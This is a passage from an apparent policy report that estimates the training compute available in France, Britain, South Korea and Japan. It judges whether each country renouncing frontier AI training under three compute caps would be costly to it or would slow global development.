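France could promise on its own to limit what its armed forces and intelligence services train, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Restricting Mistral would be harder, because the AI Act permits training above the middle cap. According to the Act's first recital, member states may not restrict the development of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. A recital is not binding, and the French government could argue that national security justifies a ban, but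 a ban would invite a challenge in court.

The EU treaties also give the EU exclusive power to conclude any international agreement that could affect its common rules. A treaty capping AI training would very likely affect them, at least for commercial developers. Most plausibly, the EU and its member states would all sign, and the EU would amend the AI Act to match. Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent, since member states joined the non-proliferation treaty individually but negotiated inspections together with Euratom, the European atomic energy community.

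A pledge by France alone would also be easy to avoid. Mistral could train its next large model in Sweden and sell it in Paris under the rules of the single market. If the pledge also covered French companies' training abroad, Mistral could move its headquarters to another member state. A French pledge would complicate the gigafactories as well. The EU and the 18 member states listed by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform have agreed to buy computing time jointly, but a French site would have to turn away training that a Spanish or German one could accept. A pledge by the whole EU would close these gaps, though it would need the agreement of both France, which could lose Mistral, and governments with no comparable company at stake.

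### Mistral's absence from the rest of the world

No leading developer relies on Mistral's models or would slow down without them. The company's Paris researchers could work for an American laboratory, perhaps without leaving the city. Europe 2031 points out that the supply chain is already producing AI chips at close to full capacity, so more data centres in Europe would change where the chips go but not how many are made. By the same reasoning, chips that France declined to use for training would go to other users.

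Mistral matters more as a source of open-weight models. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents Large 4 as a rival to the Chinese models that have dominated this market. CNAS counts 25 government-backed projects that disclose which existing model they build on. Of these, 14 use Meta's Llama, and Mistral's models are the second most common choice. A government that wants to run a strong model on its own servers but distrusts both the United States and China has few alternatives to Mistral.

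If Mistral stopped, such a government could keep using Large 4 but would not get a successor. It would probably choose a Chinese model next. Large 4's licence already limits the benefit somewhat, since Mistral planned a custom licence for it instead of the permissive Apache licence it used for Large 3. This affects who supplies AI to smaller countries but has little influence on how fast the frontier moves, because the leading developers do not wait for open models to catch up.

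If the United States and China had stopped, however, Mistral would be among the most capable developers still free to continue, with its own chips, a complete research team and investors looking for the next leader. It would also be an obvious employer for American and Chinese researchers who wanted to keep working. Mistral could exceed the middle cap within days. Exceeding the frontier cap would take years with its present site, which would give the members of an agreement time to react. Once larger sites were running, it would take only months. The United States could withhold new chips, and the Union would have to decide whether to defend a company it partly owns.

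### Verdict

France clearly passes the cost test at the low cap, since Mistral would have to abandon its largest models. It also passes at the middle cap, because Mistral's next flagship model would almost certainly exceed it. However, a cap that applied to everyone would hurt Mistral much less and might even help it. France fails at the frontier cap for now, but it will pass around 2028 if Mistral's expansion, the AION site or the campus near Paris goes ahead on the planned scale.

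If the United States and China continue development, France fails the effect test at all three caps, because other developers would build the same frontier models just as quickly. If both stop, France passes at the low and middle caps immediately, and at the frontier cap once one of the large sites is running. In either case, a pledge by the whole EU would matter much more than one by France alone, because Mistral could otherwise continue its work in another member state.

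## The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind, Britain's leading AI laboratory, works on much larger models than Mistral's, but it belongs to an American company and trains them on that company's chips. British institutions have few large computers of their own. How much a British pledge would matter therefore depends mainly on whether it covers only training runs or also the research behind them.

### Google DeepMind in London

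DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known early systems are AlphaGo, which beat the world's top Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, Google's Californian AI group, to form Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Alphabet, Google's parent company, wholly owns Google DeepMind.

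London is still a large research centre. On 24 November, Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that Google plans to buy another office building there, 6 Pancras Square. Google expects its London offices to hold thousands of people working on Gemini, Search and YouTube, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026). Google's British arm had 7,029 employees in 2024, City AM reports, but that figure includes many people outside DeepMind.

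DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show how completely the British company depends on its owner. It earned £1,325 million that year, all of it from research and development for other Alphabet companies. Those companies also employ its workforce, and Google has promised to keep it solvent.

The same accounts report far too little energy use for frontier training. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. Even if all of it had gone to AI chips, it could have run only about 530 H100-equivalents, whereas a 100-day run at the frontier cap needs 460 megawatts. Google has said it trained Gemini on its own chips across several data centres, but did not name them. Most of this training probably takes place in the United States, where Google has its largest sites. Google opened a data centre at Waltham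 Cross, north of London, in 2025, but presented it as capacity for services such as Search, Maps and its cloud.

### Isambard-AI and the public targets

The largest AI machine available to a British public body is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It cost £225 million, opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 in training. At 40% utilisation, its largest possible run in 100 days is:

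5,448 × 3.46 × 10^21 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost twice the middle cap and close to the high estimate for Mistral's largest run. Isambard-AI would need a little over five days to reach the low cap, 53 days to reach the middle cap and more than fourteen years to reach the frontier cap. But researchers from many institutions share the machine. A project with a tenth of the chips would need 53 days to reach even the low cap, so the limit would not constrain most British academics.

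The other public machines are smaller or serve other purposes. Dawn, in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel chips, and in early 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the site six times as powerful. A planned £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh is mainly for scientific simulation.

The government wants twenty times as much public AI computing by 2030, or 420 "AI exaflops", a unit that counts 8-bit operations under ideal conditions. The target equals twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI, which has about 21 AI exaflops, or 109,000 H100-equivalents in total. That is about the size of one large EU gigafactory. If all the chips were at one site and used for nothing else, they could reach the frontier cap in about nine months, which is roughly the longest a run can last and still make economic sense. The government intends to spread them over several machines and many users.

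In a separate forecast, the government says Britain will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, most of which private companies would have to build. That much capacity could power about thirteen runs at the frontier cap at once.

### Private sites announced since 2025

American companies announced two large projects in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Both involve Nscale, a British data centre company. Microsoft would use one, at Loughton in Essex, and OpenAI would use the other, Stargate UK. The table assumes that each chip in these projects is equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

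| Machine or site | Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5,400 | 1.9 × 10^25 | Running |
| Stargate UK, first stage | up to 8,000 | 20,000 | 0.7 × 10^26 | OpenAI reportedly paused the project in April 2026 |
| Loughton | about 23,000 | 57,500 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Nscale planned the first chips for early 2027 |
| Stargate UK, possible expansion | 31,000 | 77,500 | 2.7 × 10^26 | No firm commitment |
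| Public machines, 2030 target | not decided | 109,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Target |

OpenAI said only that it would "explore" using the first 8,000 chips and might expand over time, and it reportedly paused the project because of energy costs and regulation. The plan for Loughton is firmer, but Microsoft would need about 16 months to reach the frontier cap there. For now, Britain has no private site that could host a frontier run in a reasonable time.

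### British laboratories and the Sovereign AI Unit

Britain has new companies with the money to train large models. The most important one for a renunciation pledge is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving DeepMind, where he led the work on AlphaGo. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). It focuses on reinforcement learning.

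A run at the middle cap costs $28 million at the rental price assumed earlier for Abu Dhabi's government cloud, about $4 an hour for each H100-equivalent. Ineffable has raised enough to pay for almost forty such runs. A run at the frontier cap costs $2.8 billion, more than twice what the company has raised. A cap that counted only pre-training might not restrict most of Ineffable's work.

Other British companies train specialised models. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company in London, was reportedly seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion in October (Koopman 2026, *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*), about twice Mistral's. Wayve, also in London, develops models for self-driving cars. Both companies could probably continue under the MIRI draft's exceptions for specialised AI.

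The government supports the industry through its Sovereign AI Unit, which has £500 million and has backed eleven companies, according to The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026). If the unit spent all of this money on chips and buildings, it could afford about 13,500 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of what a 100-day frontier run requires. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts Britain among the few places with working government programmes for computing, models and data. It also finds that every government-backed model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier.

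### Banning the runs or banning the research

If Britain banned only large training runs on its territory, DeepMind could carry on almost as before. Its researchers in King's Cross could still design new training methods, test them on small models and pass them to colleagues for large runs in America. The ban would affect Ineffable, a few large public projects and any foreign tenant that wanted to train at Loughton, though Microsoft could use Loughton for inference instead. Extending the ban to training that British companies do abroad would cover Ineffable if it rented American chips, but would barely affect Gemini, because it is Google's model.

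Under this version of the pledge, it is largely true that Britain would give up little because the capacity is American. DeepMind is in Britain, but that does not give the government control over Google's chips or models.

A ban on frontier research, like the one in the MIRI draft, would hurt Britain much more. Google's Gemini researchers in London would have to change subjects, leave the company or emigrate. Britain would lose their salaries and taxes, and the start-ups that people like Silver create. It might also lose some goodwill from Google, which agreed in December 2025 to give British scientists priority access to DeepMind's AI technologies, according to City AM.

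The loss would still be smaller than DeepMind's annual revenue of £1.3 billion. Google could keep its London staff who work on Search, YouTube or proteins, and some Gemini researchers could move to permitted projects. The hard cases would be researchers who develop general training methods, because one method may improve both a small medical model and the next Gemini.

### Would Google slow down without London?

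Google has moved the leadership of Gemini from London to California, which partly tests whether renunciation by the United Kingdom would matter. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had already moved from London to California, took over daily operations. Google said Hassabis wanted to concentrate on science, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, but Constantin considers the move away from London the more important change.

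The head of a major coding project also moved from Britain to California. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, having researchers on two continents had complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both. If so, losing London might even make Google's work easier to organise.

Losing people can hurt a laboratory. By August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and the company had lost the Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) describes low morale and an exodus of talent. The reorganisation unsettled the London laboratory further. A former DeepMind executive said several employees had been in touch about leaving, according to ifeng (2026), a Chinese site summarising the Financial Times. But the delays and many of the departures came before the reorganisation, so they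 are poor evidence that moving work out of London slows it down.

By the end of November, Kavukcuoglu was saying that Google's models had sped up its development by helping to build better models, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026). After four months in charge, he has an obvious interest in saying so. But if he is right, Google will depend less on any one group of researchers as its models take over more of the work.

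A research ban would be much more disruptive than Google's earlier move, which relocated only some leaders and kept most of the London laboratory. It would displace hundreds or perhaps thousands of people at once, and many would not want to move their families to California. London's researchers are probably a noticeable share of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies. Google could reduce the disruption by moving some of them to its existing AI teams in Paris and Zurich.

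Google would most likely lose several months, while OpenAI and Anthropic hired some of its people outside Britain. Frontier AI as a whole would slow much less, since the other leading developers do not depend on Google's schedule. Money would not constrain Google, because its 2024 payments to DeepMind's British company were less than 1% of the $205 billion it may invest in 2026.

London would matter far more if the United States and China had both stopped. An American pledge could prevent Google from continuing in London, but the researchers could resign and join a British company or a joint project among middle powers. They already know how to build frontier models, which takes a new team years to learn. A British ban on frontier research would block that route, but a ban on training runs alone would still let them design a run for another country's chips.

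### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that developers might be approaching a point where AI improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20:

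- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The plan calls for companies to be transparent and offers them help from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. None of this amounts to renunciation, because the plan includes no limit on training and no promise to stop developing anything, in Britain or elsewhere.

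A strict reading of the first principle could still lead to a halt. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If developers had to prove that they could control a model before training it, they might have to stop now. But the Compact does not yet set out what happens if a developer cannot meet the principle. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which could be more specific.

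Britain's domestic policy points towards more AI development. Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called in an April speech for a "decisive move" towards backing British technology companies. The latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain will wait for an international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, so it has no plans to restrain its own developers first.

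Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. This role may be easier for a country without a frontier developer of its own than for the United States or China. Both of those countries still have to agree, and the Greek news site Enikos (2026), summarising Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Time is also short. The G20 summit in Manchester is due in November 2027, according to Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, and at the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs will be almost five times as big by then as they are today.

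### Verdict

If the pledge covers only training runs, Britain passes the cost test at the low cap and probably at the middle cap. Both results depend mainly on Ineffable and hold only if the cap counts reinforcement learning. Britain fails at the frontier cap because no British institution is preparing a run that large and the planned private sites are too small. If the pledge also covers frontier research, Britain passes at all three caps, since Google's London researchers would have to stop working on its largest models.

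As long as the United States keeps developing frontier AI, a UK ban on training runs fails the effect test at every cap. A UK ban on research passes only narrowly. It would probably set Google back and help its competitors, which could change which company leads but would do little to slow frontier progress.

If the United States and China both stop, a British ban on training runs would matter at the low and middle caps, because Isambard-AI could exceed them within two months. It would matter at the frontier cap once Britain had a large enough site. A ban on research would matter at all three caps immediately, because it would also stop London's researchers from working on a frontier model for someone else.

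## South Korea

South Korea's government pays Korean companies to train large models of their own. A renunciation pledge could therefore end a public programme that is already producing models. One of the companies, SK Telecom, has published enough detail to show how large its training runs are.

### An elimination contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT started the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, modify and run without a foreign developer, and it aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Fifteen consortia applied, according to *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

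Roughly every six months the ministry evaluates the teams' newest models, drops the weakest team and gives the others more resources. In the first two rounds, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.

In the first round, the state rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million, less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026.

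NC AI finished last in January 2026. The ministry also disqualified Naver, because its model used components from Alibaba to process images and sound. Naver said it could replace them with its own at any time, but the ministry refused to reinstate it. The vacant place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in 2025.

Motif was eliminated in August. The ministry praised its technology but rated its model less usable than the others, as Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. Renting them costs the state around 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

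### How much computing A.X K1 took

SK Telecom released its first model for the contest, A.X K1, in January 2026. According to the company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

The rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) comes from counting what each parameter does. When a token passes forward through the network, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The computer then works backwards from the error. It needs two more operations per parameter to pass the error back through the layers, and another two to work out how to change the parameter. That makes six operations per active parameter for every token:

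6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Like Mistral Large 4, A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model, so only the active parameters count. A typical layer has 192 small networks called experts. A router sends each token to eight of them, and one more expert handles every token. Using all 519 billion parameters would give 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, almost sixteen times too high, and would wrongly put the model above the middle cap. A treaty that relies on this formula has to specify active parameters.

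The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with each other, which grows with the length of the text. SK Telecom did most of the training on passages of only 4,096 tokens, so the omission matters little here.

The chip count gives a similar estimate. SK Telecom planned to use 1,024 H200s for 75 days and expected 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second from each, which would total 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. In early tests each chip ran at only a quarter of that speed. Engineers roughly tripled the speed by changing how they divided the work between chips and by using 8-bit numbers, but the speed was still below plan. SK Telecom therefore increased the number of chips to 1,536 after several days, and pre-training took about 73 days.

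If the run took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, each chip averaged about 2 × 10^14 operations per second, half the rate expected at 40% utilisation. A team new to runs of this size may therefore need twice as many chips as the usual assumptions suggest.

A.X K1 took twice the computing that the low cap allows, a fifth of the middle cap and a five-hundredth of the frontier cap.

A.X K1's successor took slightly less compute to train. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with the same number of active parameters, trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. SK Telecom trained it on 512 B200s in about 70 days, and it scored more than 30 percentage points higher than A.X K1 on some benchmarks. Better data accounts for much of the gain. SK Telecom had collected 16.2 trillion tokens but had the computing power and time to pre-train on only about half of them.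 Under the low cap, it would have had to stop at about 5 trillion.

### Results against foreign models

SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models from the previous summer and autumn, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.6. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on a mathematics competition, ahead of DeepSeek's 88.4 and GLM's 86.0. It did much worse than both on questions about long documents, scoring 36 against their 53 and 54.

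The second round gave a broader comparison. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, lists the teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular set of benchmarks:

| Team | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies (eliminated) | Motif 3 | 47 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 |

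The ministry ranked Motif 3 tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. Critics suspected that teams had tuned their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation.

South Korea's strongest developer is thus no longer in the contest. A pledge would still bind Motif.

Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung called South Korea one of the three leading AI powers when he announced these results. Third place was a reasonable claim in August, though South Korea was far behind the top two. The claim has been less certain since October, when Mistral released Large 4, which probably took five to ten times as much computing as A.X K1. The government has lowered its expectations for the contest. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon now wants to bring the Korean models closer to the open-weight models in use worldwide (Lee, 2026,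 *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*), and even the best of those trail the frontier.

### The 260,000 chips

In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 chips. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai Motor Group and the government would get 50,000 each, and Naver Cloud 60,000. The four companies would therefore get 81% of the chips. *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026) describes the companies' share as purchases they had announced for themselves.

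By November 2026 the government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s and expected the rest of its share by early 2027, according to Nam (2026) in *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*. That total includes chips ordered but not yet received. The first purchase, of about 10,000 chips, has arrived. The government ordered the second, of 9,704 chips for about 2 trillion won, in June through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice, according to 김 (2026) in *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행*.

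Hyundai is at an earlier stage. In late November a state fund approved 2.2 trillion won for Hyundai's first 20,000 or so chips (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). A special-purpose company will own the chips, house them at Saemangeum, an industrial zone on reclaimed land, and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other group companies for work on self-driving cars and robots.

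The table counts each chip as 2.5 H100s, except the 2,256 H200s in the first government purchase, which count as one each.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time to middle cap | Time to frontier cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First government purchase (10,104) | 22,000 | 13 days | 3.6 years | Delivered |
| All government orders so far | 52,500 | 6 days | 18 months | Partly delivered |
| Hyundai's first 20,000 | 50,000 | 6 days | 19 months | Financed |
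| Naver's 60,000 | 150,000 | 2 days | 6 months | Promised |
| All 260,000 | 650,000 | 11 hours | 45 days | Mostly promised |

These times assume 40% utilisation and one undivided cluster. SK Telecom's B200s ran at about half the assumed speed on A.X K2, so a similar team would need almost twice as long.

Some of the promised chips may never arrive. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and Elon Musk said that many of the company's deals were handshake agreements with Huang. Nvidia assured the ministry that it would still deliver.

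Not all of the chips that have arrived are in use, either. Vice Minister Ryu said in November that the first 10,000 were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). But Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* cites industry sources who put the share in use in September at 51.8%. That would leave about 4,900 idle, almost ten times as many as SK Telecom used to train A.X K2. The government had divided the chips among 215 projects, so a shortage of computing power for one large model does not mean the country is short of chips.

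### Gigawatt plans

President Lee Jae Myung announced a much larger programme in June 2026. It provides for at least 1,350 trillion won ($880 billion) of investment over ten years and 18.4 gigawatts of data centres (Dina 2026, *South Korea AI investment*). That much electricity could power 40 simultaneous runs at the frontier cap.

The money is not enough to build all the data centres. Samsung and SK Hynix will spend 800 trillion won of it on memory chip factories, which leaves about $360 billion for data centres and robots. Even if all of that went to data centres, it would pay for about 11 gigawatts, including chips, at the cost per gigawatt of Amazon's New Carlisle site. Tenants would have to pay for much of the rest.

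SK Telecom is building a gigawatt-scale AI cloud in South Korea to an Nvidia design, and Naver plans to expand to a similar size, according to 권 (2026) in *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져*. A full gigawatt would hold about 625,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two 100-day runs at the frontier cap. The sites already operating are much smaller. NHN Cloud's Seoul site, one of the larger ones, has 7,656 Nvidia chips, according to 한 (2026) in *엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다*. At the speed SK Telecom achieved with A.X K2, that site could reach the middle cap in a month but would need about eight years to reach the frontier cap.

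### A second programme from 2027

The release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 convinced the government that the contest was too small. It plans to start a separate frontier AI project in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the contest's budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would go to training data. The state would take an equity stake, possibly in a joint company of the leading developers, and the companies would have to match its investment.

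In training, a Vera Rubin chip can do the work of roughly four to nine H100s, depending on whether the developer uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The 10,000 chips could therefore reach the middle cap within a week and the frontier cap in 11 to 24 months. If the companies bought another 10,000, the combined cluster could reach the frontier cap in 5 to 12 months.

The declared goal is a more modest one, to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open-weight models. Even that goal may be out of date by the time the project delivers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the frontier will have moved by next year, and wants the government to define its target. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the original contest would be worth continuing if the new project succeeded, because companies and public bodies would choose the stronger model.

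### What a pledge would take away

The contest would lose its purpose under the low cap. With 1,000 B200s for six months, each remaining team could do a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP at the speed SK Telecom achieved, eight times the limit. The teams could still train small models or adapt foreign ones, but the ministry eliminated Naver for relying on far less foreign material than an adapted model would contain.

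The middle cap would allow the models SK Telecom has built so far, but it would defeat most of the frontier project's purpose, because 10,000 Vera Rubin chips make little sense for runs they could finish in a week. South Korea would lose relatively little money, since the government has not yet spent the 4.7 trillion won and the companies could use most of their chips for other work. It would mainly lose the models it hoped to build and, probably, many of the researchers who know how to train them.

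South Korea's aim of becoming a top-three AI power makes the pledge politically difficult. President Lee has told Koreans that speed is "the only way to survive", and he would have trouble explaining why the country should stop while the two leading countries continued.

Security is the better argument for a national model. The American order of June 2026 affected South Korea too, and Kan and colleagues think American developers may eventually stop selling outside access to their most capable models. Open-weight models are only a partial answer, since their licences can impose limits. Kimi K3's, for example, requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate separate terms with Moonshot. Kan and colleagues conclude that only a country that trains its own model on its own chips is fully protected.

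South Korea's programme falls short of that standard. Its teams train on American chips, and SK Telecom took much of the English training text for A.X K2 from datasets that Nvidia publishes and generated some of the training data with stronger open models. If foreign developers stopped publishing, Korean developers would lose some of their sources of training data. Under the pledge, South Korea would therefore lose the chance to update its own fallback. That chance has some value to a government worried about cyberattacks, but less than full independence would have.

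### Whether Korean abstention would slow anyone else

South Korea's renunciation of frontier AI would almost certainly not matter while the United States and China continue developing it. No leading developer depends on Korean models, and the 260,000 chips promised to the country equal about 1% of the computing power the world will probably have at the end of 2026. South Korea has more influence through its memory chips, but a promise not to train models would not affect their export.

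The strongest argument that South Korea's renunciation would matter is that other governments may copy its AI programme. For about $350 million in public money, the country got several teams that can train large models from scratch. Kan and colleagues take this as a sign that building such capacity is cheaper than most people think. The teams also publish their work. For example, SK Telecom's report on A.X K2 explains a cheaper way to train a model to read long documents. If South Korea renounced such work, other governments would have one less example to follow, and developers everywhere would have fewer methods to use.

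South Korea's renunciation might reduce the number of countries with national models, but it would hardly slow frontier AI development. Chinese developers publish stronger models and comparable methods, and a government that wants its own model has other examples to follow.

The case that South Korea's renunciation would matter is much stronger if the United States and China have both stopped. South Korea would then have chips, experienced teams and large industrial companies in one country, whereas the Gulf states lack the developers and Britain lacks the chips. The government could pass the middle cap in one to two weeks by pooling its existing orders. Passing the frontier cap would take at least 18 months, which would give other countries time to react. Once Naver or the frontier project had all its chips running, those countries might have only about half a year.

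### Verdict

South Korea clearly passes the cost test at the low cap, because SK Telecom has already exceeded it twice and the state is paying for more runs above it. It also passes at the middle cap, since the frontier project has a planned budget and a start date and would make little sense under that limit. It fails at the frontier cap for now because no Korean developer is preparing a run that large, though one could do so around 2028 if the promised chips arrive.

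South Korea fails the effect test at all three caps while the United States and China continue. If both stop, it passes immediately at the low and middle caps, and at the frontier cap once one of the larger clusters is running.

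## Japan

Japan has promised far more public money for AI and chips than South Korea has for its models, but Japan's largest training run with published figures is only about as big as SK Telecom's. CNAS finds that Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment worldwide, though CNAS's totals combine early plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Most of Japan's public spending on AI and chips goes to a chip manufacturer.

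### Where the public money goes

Rapidus, a manufacturer founded in 2022 to make the most advanced type of chip, aims to begin mass production in Hokkaido in 2027. Most of its prospective customers are foreign. The essay *Who controls compute supply chains* puts state support for its research and development at ¥2.35 trillion ($14.6 billion) by May 2026. The government also invested ¥100 billion in Rapidus shares in fiscal 2025, which began in April 2025, and planned to invest another ¥150 billion in fiscal 2026, according to a progress report from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026).

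| Purpose | Public money | Use in training large models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing at Rapidus | ¥2.6 trillion up to fiscal 2026 | None directly |
| National model and its data centre | ¥387 billion in fiscal 2026, up to ¥1 trillion over five years | Most of it |
| Subsidised computing | Up to ¥72.5 billion | Some of it |

The computing subsidies go to five companies that provide computing power to AI developers, according to the OECD's *METI Subsidies for AI Computational Resources under the Economic Security Promotion Act* (2026). The table has no separate row for data centres because the largest state-funded one belongs to the model programme.

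At most 15% of this money is relevant to training large models if only the first year of the model programme counts, and at most 29% if the government pays the full ¥1 trillion. The real share is lower because the table leaves out subsidies for foreign chipmakers' factories in Japan, such as TSMC's in Kumamoto.

The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について* lists ¥502.7 billion of AI spending across all ministries in fiscal 2026, excluding most support for chipmaking. Of this, 77% goes to the national model programme. The remaining amount, about ¥115 billion ($720 million), covers everything else, from earthquake research to unmanned military vehicles.

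### Developers with small training runs

Several Japanese organisations have trained large models from scratch. The models below use all their parameters for every token, so the rule of thumb for training compute applies directly.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Informatics | LLM-jp-3 172B | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
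| Preferred Networks | PLaMo-100B | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2-70B | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.9 × 10^24 |

The first two are above the low cap, and the third is just below it. The state helped pay for the computing used for both larger models through GENIAC, a support programme for developers that began in 2024.

SoftBank, a telecoms company, has also built a model with about 460 billion parameters. It has not published the amount of training data, but the model is almost certainly above the low cap. Even if only a quarter of its parameters were active, training on 1.4 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the cap. NTT, the former state telephone company, has built a smaller model, tsuzumi 2, which has 30 billion parameters and can run on a single chip. A model of that size can be trained on up to 5.6 trillion tokens and stay below the low cap.

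Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, has so far relied on other developers' models. Faisal's *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (2026) describes one product that coordinates models from several laboratories and another that adapts open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek to Japanese. Sakana is now preparing its first model built from scratch, Sawara, and plans to release a small version in early 2027 and a larger one later. EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reports that Sakana intends customers to run the small version on their own premises. The low cap might allow the small version but rule out the larger one.

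### The national model

The government has chosen a new company, Noetra, to build a national model. Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda lead it, and 44 companies and organisations have invested. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, previously led work on Sarashina at SoftBank. Preferred Networks, whose engineers do much of the development, also has its head overseeing joint research, according to IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026).

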